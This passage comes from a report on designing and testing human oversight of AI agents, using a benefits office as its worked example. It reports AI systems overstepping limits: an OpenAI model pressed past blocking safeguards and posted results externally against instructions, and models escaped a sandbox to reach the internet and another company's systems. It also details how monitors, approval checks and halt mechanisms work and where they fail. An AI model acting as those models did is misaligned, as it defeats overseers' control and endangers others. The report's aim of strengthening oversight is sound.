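According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions. That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because most of the requests were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They had evidently read the plans they rejected, though they may have rejected many because they were poorly designed rather than dangerous.

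An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers gives stronger evidence. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain that fall, but not why about five in six testers approved the command early on. Some may not have understood it, and others may have cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Sending fewer requests would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the requests also have to make the danger obvious to the reader.

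People who tire of approval requests find ways to stop them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. An office that relies on approvals should remove these options or check regularly who has used them. Removing them without changing anything else may just lead to more approvals from people who haven't read the request.

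### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users oversee an AI agent differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between the user's messages, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

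Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each action and start watching for trouble. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

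The agent sometimes stops to ask a question, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. This helps if the agent tends to be unsure about the things it gets wrong, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that the agent shows no sign of doubting, such as using the wrong person's bank records.

Anthropic cautions that its findings may not apply to other kinds of work. Programmers can run code and see whether it works, while a caseworker who watches the agent stop a payment can't tell from the screen whether the claimant was entitled to it. The data also end in early 2026, and the models and the product have changed since.

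The company argues that it is too early for rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It has a commercial interest in agents that pause less often, but its experiment supports the narrower point that an approval requirement can provide little protection.

### When OpenAI paused a long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model that had gone through the company's usual tests. Those tests suited earlier models, which would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction. This model often kept trying instead.

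In one case, the user had told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the task's public instructions called for posting them on an outside site. The model followed the public instructions, although restrictions should have prevented this. In another case, the model kept seeking material after a safeguard had blocked it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and the purpose was clear only from the whole sequence. The model had openly described that purpose in its messages to the user. The problem was that the safeguards checked one action at a time.

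OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures and trained the model to keep following instructions through long tasks, where it had tended to lose track of them. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI re-ran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The result is encouraging, but this was not a strong test, because the team had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind and the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a re-run. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed.

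The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and the team later adjusted it to interrupt less often when nothing was wrong. The user still decides what to do after an alert, so approval fatigue can return if most alerts are false.

### How long does it take to stop an agent?

According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards, the company's research systems should stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out the halt. Output also stops if that system goes down. The servers that run the model enforce the halt, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. The delay arises because those servers briefly store their permission to continue, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

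Stopping time is measured from when someone decides to intervene, and reaching that decision can take much longer. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on the November document, describes a case from 20 September in which a model in training gained limited internet access. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

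A reviewer should therefore ask how long it would take to halt the system after its first wrong action, including the time to detect the error, get someone's attention, decide what to do and stop the system. An agent in the benefits office that handles one claim a minute could stop 150 payments while staff spent two and a half hours discussing whether it was faulty.

OpenAI has since stopped leaving this decision to people in the most serious cases. If its monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically and a security team gets a call. The benefits office could similarly pause the agent whenever it stops more than ten payments in an hour, and let staff investigate while payments continue. This would sometimes pause an agent that is working properly, but a few hours' delay in checking claims would do little harm.

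### Approve, monitor or restrict?

An organisation can ask people to approve every step or only the important ones, have another AI monitor the agent, or limit what the agent may do. For the benefits office, the choice determines how long a caseworker has for each decision.

| Arrangement | Decisions per day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 1,200 | 30 seconds |
| Approve each email to an employer, stopped payment and letter separately | 600 | 1 minute |
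| Remove the emails, and approve the stopped payment and letter together | 200 | 3 minutes |
| Let the agent prepare 50 files, and leave the suspensions to caseworkers | 50 | 12 minutes |

Approving every step is the weakest of these options, although it sounds the strictest. Thirty seconds is too short to check a bank record, and 200 of the day's requests would be just to open a file. Step-by-step approval makes sense for a short trial with a few claims, while staff learn what the agent does.

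Requiring approval only for consequential steps can greatly reduce the number of approval requests in some kinds of work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of almost a million by agents built on its models. A person approving only those would see about one request for every 125 actions. However, an AI model classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can undo a lot. In the benefits office, by contrast, half of the agent's steps affect someone outside the office.

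Somebody also has to list the consequential actions in advance, and the list won't cover harm that builds up from minor steps, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. Changing one line of a claimant's record may look trivial even though next month's payment depends on it.

Another AI can check every action. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The check is now the default for most Claude Code users. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

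By the same numbers, a tired reviewer might add little to such a check. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the check let through, so together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. A person who saw only a few difficult cases might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous actions. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded with the check on. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the value of monitoring them.

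Evidence from real use also favours the automated check. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is less firm because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

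Monitoring also takes extra computing, about 20% for OpenAI's new system by the company's own account (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The benefits office has a larger problem. A check on software commands looks for actions that are plainly destructive or outside the task, but stopping payments is the benefits agent's task. The monitor would need the information that the €400 was a loan from a sister, but it works from the same file as the agent.

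Restricting the agent avoids this problem, because an agent with no access to the payments software can't stop the wrong payment even if it misreads a file. But a restricted agent can also do less. Anthropic describes confining an agent to a closed environment as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new ability. Confinement can also fail. 日本時事新聞 reports that models in an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026 got out of an environment that should have had no internet access and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An ordinary office agent's situation is very different, but a reviewer should still have someone try to get past the limits before relying on them.

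These approaches work best when access is restricted first, because that leaves fewer actions to approve or monitor. People can then approve the few consequential actions that remain, with the original documents in front of them, while an automated monitor covers the rest. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even when its own check is switched on.

In the benefits office, the agent could be allowed to collect the records and draft the letter, but not to email employers or stop payments. The caseworkers would get 50 prepared files a day and have 12 minutes for each. If the agent saves them five minutes of collecting records per file, they could check about 85 files in the same 600 minutes. That is still far fewer than 200, which may disappoint the office after paying for an agent. The office could give the agent more access later, starting with actions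 that are easy to reverse, such as requesting a missing payslip from the claimant.

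## How can oversight be tested before launch?

Any plan for human oversight includes an assumption about how well people will correct errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI review for US food-benefit payments, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, and also tests rates of 60% and 100%. Assumed rates are reasonable in a policy study, but an office about to launch a system can measure its own rate by planting known errors among realistic cases in a trial run whose results aren't used. It can also practice stopping the system and follow a test complaint through to a remedy.

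### Running the system without effect

In a silent trial, also called shadow running, the system processes live cases in its intended setting, but the people doing the work don't see its output. *STEP* (2026), a paper on testing AI in pathology laboratories, explains that this can reveal failures that are hard or impossible to find in old data.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a failure. The team's model examined ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which had an obstruction that would need surgery. In development it scored 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On 523 kidneys in the silent trial it scored 0.50 and labelled every one obstructed. Adjusting for the new patients' younger age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was that the team had trained the model on JPEG images, and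 the new ones were PNG files. Saving them as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85, and a retrained model scored 0.91 on a later group of patients.

The benefits office could run its system silently for four weeks while payments continue as normal. The office should note which records are missing and how many flags arrive each day, because a plan based on an average of 200 flags would fail on a Monday with 350. An experienced caseworker from another team could then fully check 200 randomly chosen flags, which would take 40 hours at 12 minutes each. If 20 are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 15%.

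The office should decide beforehand what error rate it will accept. If its limit is 12%, this result is inconclusive and someone needs to check more flags. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which concerns systems that route work between AI tools, also recommends breaking results down by type of case, because a good average can hide poor results on one kind of work.

A silent trial doesn't test oversight, because the caseworkers never see a flag. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a sales-forecasting system, therefore follows its silent trial (shadow running) with a limited pilot that measures how planners review the forecasts. Standards for silent trials are also unsettled. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review found huge variation in how researchers run them.

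### Planting known errors

Airports have a well-developed way of testing people with planted errors. Bombs and guns hardly ever appear in luggage, so screeners get little practice at spotting them, and their employers can't tell who would miss one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which the UK has kept in amended form, sets rules for threat image projection systems. Nothing may warn the screener that an image is fake. The screener gets a message after a hit, a miss or an alarm over a bag with no fake in it. The system stores each person's results for at least 12 months, and screeners receive an individual evaluation every six months. At many airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before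 they resume screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

Guidance on AI is less demanding. In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to document a test plan, including the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. It lists "mystery shopping" only as an option to consider. In this kind of test, an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

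The benefits office can build its test from the flags it checked during the silent trial. Twenty of those flags were wrong, and the office can make another 40 wrong by altering correctly flagged files, for example by adding a letter showing that an apparent wage payment was a loan. With the 140 flags that are still correct, the set contains 200 files, 60 of them with errors. Each caseworker receives a different 40 files, 12 of them with errors, and checks ten a day alongside their usual work. No payment depends on the result.

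With a 10% error rate, the office could find 60 real errors by checking about 600 flags, so it would not need to alter files to plant any. At 1%, it would have to check about 6,000 flags, which would take 1,200 hours. Planting errors is therefore most useful when a system rarely makes them.

For each file, the office should record whether the caseworker noticed the problem, what they did about it and how long they took, because people can notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases without one.

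### What 42 out of 60 means

Suppose the caseworkers notice 42 of the 60 errors, a rate of 70%. Another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different figure, so the office needs to know how far the true rate could be from 70%. It can use the Wilson interval, a standard statistical method for finding the range of true rates that fit the result.

If caseworkers really noticed 50% of errors, the office would expect them to find 30 out of 60, and chance would rarely change that by more than 8. Since 42 is further away than that, the office can rule out 50%. A true rate of 60% predicts 36, give or take about 7, so 42 fits. The rates that fit run from about 57% to 80%. For a rate *p* from *n* cases, the limits at 95% confidence are

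(*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)) / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

If the office repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate.

As with the comprehension test, a perfect score on 60 cases is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases when there are no misses. People with a true miss rate of 5% would have only a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 errors (0.95⁶⁰). To lower the limit to 1%, the office would need to test people on 300 errors and have them catch every one.

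Both methods assume that the results are independent. If all five caseworkers judged the same 12 errors, the office would have 60 answers, but one unusually hard file would count five times. Individual scores are also too uncertain to use for ranking staff. A caseworker who notices 8 of 12 errors has an interval of about 39% to 86%.

Only cancelling a wrong flag protects the claimant, so the pass mark should apply to cancellations. Suppose the caseworkers notice 42 of the 60 wrong flags and cancel 38. They have stopped 63% of the errors, with an interval of about 51% to 74%. If the office had decided beforehand that the lower end of the interval must be at least 60%, the caseworkers would fail, because they would need 44 cancellations to pass. The office should also check the results for each type of error. If 15 of the errors involved irregular wages and caseworkers cancelled only 3 of those,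 claimants who work shifts would have little protection, even though caseworkers cancelled 78% of the other errors.

A caseworker who cancelled every flag would stop every error, so the office has to count mistaken cancellations too. Suppose caseworkers cancel 7 of the 140 correct flags, or 5%. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two rates into a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which expresses how well people tell errors from correct cases:

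*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct cases rejected)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. With shares of 63% and 5%, *d′* is about 2. Someone who cancels 80% of wrong flags and 12.5% of correct ones also has a *d′* of about 2, so that person is more willing to cancel flags but no better at telling wrong flags from correct ones.

This helps the office decide what to do after a poor result. If it tells caseworkers to cancel whenever they are in doubt, they will immediately stop more errors, but the office will also continue more payments that should have ended. To raise *d′*, the office has to give caseworkers better information, more time or more practice.

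### Why test results can be too good

Errors make up 30% of the test files but only about 10% of the real flags. People miss more of what they rarely see, so reviewers may catch a larger share of the errors in the test than in real work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays known to contain a T, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays. The office could lower errors to 10% of the test by using 540 correct flags instead of 140, but the test would take twelve days instead of four.

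People also behave differently when they know nothing is at stake. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists wanted to call back between 18.5% and 34% of the women whose scans they read, compared with about 10% in normal practice. The paper suggests they may have expected more cancers than usual and knew that no patient would be called back. They also lacked the earlier scans they would normally consult. Caseworkers in a test might similarly cancel more flags of every kind, which is another reason to count mistaken cancellations.

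Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and his co-authors asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threat images from their airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. After adjusting for the extra missed images in their sample, they found 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

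The benefits office can check for this because its test includes 20 real errors. If caseworkers notice 32 of the 40 altered files but only 10 of the 20 real errors, the altered files are probably too easy and the overall 70% is too high. Even the real errors are only those the experienced caseworker recognised. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested automated reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, warns that the most common errors in real papers could be the ones reviewers are worst at finding.

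Even if the office copies the planned workload in the test, the work may become harder after launch if a manager adds other duties or sets targets that reward speed. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, note that detection can decline during repetitive visual work, although they say little is known about how this affects radiologists. Recording the time of each decision would let the office look for a similar decline.

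Tests can still be useful. In *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, readers' scores on standard sets of mammograms were related to later changes in how many cancers they found in real screening. But a limited launch must follow the tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends careful monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance. The office could start with 20 flags a day and keep planting errors, as long as the software prevents a planted flag from stopping anyone's payment. Planting errors might also help caseworkers catch real ones, but Becker and his co-authors found that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones, so the office should keep varying the errors it plants.

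### How to read an override rate

A vendor may tell the benefits office that caseworkers elsewhere override only 6% of its system's flags. The rate could be low because the system is accurate or because caseworkers accept its flags without checking them. These three invented offices have the same override rate.

| Out of 1,000 flags checked | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 60 | 200 | 100 |
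| Wrong flags that caseworkers cancel | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| Correct flags that caseworkers cancel | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong flags that take effect | 0 | 140 | 94 |

Caseworkers in Office A are excellent at spotting wrong flags, those in Office B miss most of them, and those in Office C do no better than if they cancelled flags at random. The override rate alone can't distinguish the three offices, so a reviewer should ask how many flags were wrong and how the vendor knows.

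Even an override rate close to the error rate can mislead. With the benefits office's 10% error rate and the cancellation rates from its test, the expected override rate is

(0.10 × 0.63) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 10.8%

This is less reassuring than it looks next to a 10% error rate, because more than a third of the wrong flags still take effect and about four in ten overrides are mistakes.

The ICO expects organisations to log every override and the reason for it. Its earlier advice, as reported in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), also called for monitoring reports to identify reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show they have genuinely assessed its output. An override log can't provide that evidence for a caseworker who never overrides anything, so the office also needs its record of the files that person opened, their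 results on planted errors and an independent check of some flags they left in place.

### Rehearsing a stop and the return to manual work

A stop drill should begin with an unannounced fault, because most people in the heart-sound experiment did not realise that the AI was failing. The office sets up test claimants in the payments software, and the organiser makes the system flag all those who work for a particular employer. The organiser records when somebody notices, when a person who can halt the system is told, when new flags stop, and when the payments software confirms that pending suspensions are on hold. The organiser also counts the test payments that stop before then.

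The office might set three conditions for a pass: the system stops no test payments after the order to halt, the list of affected claimants is complete, and staff restore every lost payment by the next day. It should then repeat the drill when the manager is on leave. Gan and Gan warn against drawing conclusions from an impressive demonstration run with every resource available.

After the halt, the system stays off for two days while caseworkers choose claims themselves. The office records how many they check and how many mistakes they make, and compares both with the minimum standard it set beforehand. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long the fallback must last while developers fix the system. If that period is two weeks, a two-day rehearsal can't show that staff could keep going that long, so the office should at least confirm that it has enough people for the remaining days.

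A drill at launch also cannot measure any later loss of skill. In a colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan cite, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so lost skill may not be the only cause. In Gan and Gan's own simulation, an organisation with a very good automated checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed, because staff had stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75%.

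Training staff after the system fails may be too late. Suppose skill fades by 10% a month and new training takes four months to have any effect. By Gan and Gan's arithmetic, staff would need about 37% more skill than the minimum when the system stops (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37) to stay above that minimum until the training helps.

Some regulators therefore require regular practice. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Operators also practise specified emergencies and take an operating test every year. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. The benefits office could adopt a modest version, such as one day a month without flags and a yearly test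 on files that the system has not processed.

### Following a test complaint to its remedy

Tradewind AI's *RAI Toolkit*, a set of questions for US defence projects, asks whether there is a portal for flagging concerns, a process for responding to incidents and a procedure for finding the root causes of failures. An office could answer yes to all three without knowing whether anyone reads the messages sent through the portal, but it can find out by sending test messages.

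In the benefits office, a tester plays the claimant who lost a payment over her sister's €400 loan. The tester has only the letter a real claimant would get and the phone number on it. The organiser records when each person receives the complaint, what they do with it, whether payments resume while they consider it, and when the missing money arrives. The drill continues until the money is in the test account, because an office can mark a complaint as resolved while the payment still needs someone's signature.

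The organiser can also give two other test claimants the same error and have them stay silent. The office passes only if someone reports the cause and also finds the two silent claimants. Other testers could post a letter without a claim number or complain through a welfare adviser, since a process that handles phone complaints well may fail with other kinds.

Testers know something is wrong and have been told to complain, so the drill can't show how many real claimants would do so. It also can't show how the office would cope with many complaints. By the earlier estimate, about 17 people a day would wrongly lose their payments, or 85 in a working week. If a third of them complained, about 28 complaints a week would need investigating, possibly by the same five caseworkers.

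## Who inside the organisation owns a problem?

An organisation can put someone in charge of an AI system and still have nobody who will stop a mistaken suspension. Being responsible for the system can mean noticing problems, fixing them, deciding whether to stop the system, or answering to the people it has harmed. One person can hold several of these duties, but people often accept one and assume that a colleague has the others.

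Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office reports that the system keeps flagging people whose employer has changed its name, and the IT manager asks the vendor for a correction. Both could truthfully say that they did their jobs, but nobody has decided whether today's suspensions should go ahead, and nobody has contacted the people who lost money last week.

### What each duty requires

Each duty needs a named person who has accepted it, because a duty assigned to a department falls to whoever reads the message. It also needs a deputy. By the earlier estimate, about 17 people a day wrongly lose their payments, so if the only person who can halt the system takes two weeks off, about 170 more people could lose money before anyone acts.

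The budget has to cover time as well as money. If the office gets 28 complaints a week and tracing the cause of each takes half an hour, the person tracing them needs 14 hours a week, or two full days. Stopping the system also costs money, because the office will pay some doubtful claims while it is off. Each person also needs the power to act without asking someone who may be unavailable or have a reason to refuse.

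Many organisations record duties in a responsibility chart. A common version, RACI, lists who does each task (responsible), who answers for it (accountable), who must be consulted and who must be informed. It has no place for deputies, budgets or powers, so the benefits office would need to add them. The office's chart could look like this, with invented names.

| Duty | Owner and deputy | Budget | Power |
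|---|---|---|---|
| Notice problems | Novak, senior caseworker; Lind | Two days a week away from casework | See every flag, complaint and cancellation |
| Fix them | Brandt, IT manager; Sorel | Paid support hours from the vendor | Change settings and demand a correction under the contract |
| Stop the system | Moreau, head of claimant services; Hahn | Ten days of payments on unchecked claims | Halt all or part of it without anyone's permission |
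| Answer to claimants | Keller, head of appeals; Weiss | A fund for urgent payments and claimants' costs | Restore payments, apologise and compensate |

Moreau is also the overall owner, who settles disputes between the others and fills any vacancy. The office shouldn't give the power to stop the system to anyone whose bonus depends on its savings. A reviewer can test the chart by asking each person separately, without showing them the chart, what they would do about a fault and who covers for them. The chart isn't ready if, for example, Hahn doesn't know about being a deputy.

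### Where ownership usually breaks down

A project team often builds or buys the system, launches it and leaves. Within a month, the people who know why payments stop at five o'clock, or which test results worried them, may be working on something else. Faults that appear later reach a team that never agreed to own them and has no money to fix them. The office can prevent this by making the handover a condition of launch. Each owner accepts the duty in writing and receives the budget for it, and someone from the project team stays available for the first few months.

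If only the supplier can change the model, Brandt may be responsible for fixing a fault but able only to open a support ticket. The contract therefore needs to set a deadline for correcting faults and require the supplier to give notice before any update. The office also needs a control it can use without the supplier, such as a setting that makes flags lapse.

Committees can be good at setting policy and comparing risks, but one that meets every four weeks can't stop a faulty system promptly. At 17 wrongful suspensions a day, about 340 people would lose money between meetings. The committee can decide in advance when the system should be stopped, and leave one person on call to apply that decision.

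### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that looks for the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, investigated the crash.

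According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't correctly predict her path.

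The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because a false alarm could cause a dangerous manoeuvre. The system did not alert Vasquez when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash. By then braking could not prevent one, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

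The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's design turned this off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

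Uber relied on Vasquez instead. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time, and it gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when automation seldom fails. Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

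Uber could have noticed the danger because cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Through these reviews, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more cars but removed the person best placed to see that a driver was watching television.

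The division had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had those duties, so the same person had to keep the tests running and question them. No document set out which people and departments were responsible for assessing risk.

According to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018), a manager named Robbie Miller emailed the head of the division, other executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He warned that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that several backup drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained. Five days was too little time to retrain the drivers but enough to pause the tests. Somebody had the power to do that, since Uber stopped testing on public roads at all its centres the day after Herzberg died.

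When Uber resumed tests nine months later, each car had two operators again, and supervisors received an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber and Volvo had found a way to run both braking systems together. Uber had also made its safety staff independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars, and any employee could now ask for tests to stop.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). The local prosecutors had worked with Uber, so a neighbouring county's attorney, Sheila Polk, reviewed the case. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to the local prosecutors. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised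 probation.

NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone. According to the NTSB, however, she was looking at the spot where she had left her personal phone.

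### When blame falls on the person with little control

Within days of the Tempe crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Before the NTSB had finished its investigation, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discussed the crash as a possible "moral crumple zone", where blame falls on someone who had limited control.

Her main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe that helped set off the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks,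 a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on "human error".

Vasquez doesn't fit the idea perfectly, because she had more control in the last few seconds than anyone else and the rule against phones was clear. But she had no say over the braking design, the crew size or whether anyone watched the recordings, and the people who did had months to change these things. Blaming her may be fair, but it is incomplete, and an organisation that only blames her will put the next operator in the same position. Some jobs may also be impossible for anyone to do well. Elish reports that Google changed the direction of its self-driving programme after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in difficult moments.

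Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a well-publicised accident, when little else is known. This is a good reason to record who controls what before launch.

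In the benefits office, the person most likely to be blamed is a caseworker who had three minutes for a check that takes twelve. A reviewer can check for this problem before launch by imagining a serious failure, asking whom the office would discipline, and comparing that person's powers with those on the chart. If they don't match, the office should give the person more power or move the duty to someone who has enough.

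### Can a system leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know and control what it does. But if a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, neither may be able to predict what it will do, so blaming them seems unfair. Blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

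Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. When people decide whether to release a system they can't predict, they can also decide who will answer for it. Similarly, a manager can be responsible for having a caseworker's mistake corrected without having predicted who would make it.

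The Tempe crash supports Johnson more than Matthias. Nobody could have predicted exactly how the software would classify Herzberg, but Uber had trained its operators to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Most of what went wrong was a known kind of risk that Uber had not adequately managed.

Assigning responsibility in advance determines who must act and explain, but not who deserves blame or who is legally liable. If Keller has done everything reasonable and the system makes an error that nobody could have foreseen, Keller still owes the claimant her money and an apology, but it would be unfair to punish Keller. Some victims will find that unsatisfying. An organisation can also abuse the method by assigning responsibility to someone with no power, who then becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they couldn't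 control.

### How OpenAI, Microsoft and British finance assign responsibility

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only severe risks, such as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths. It assigns responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC must comply with California's law on frontier AI, and OpenAI Ireland Limited must comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the severe risks for EU purposes.

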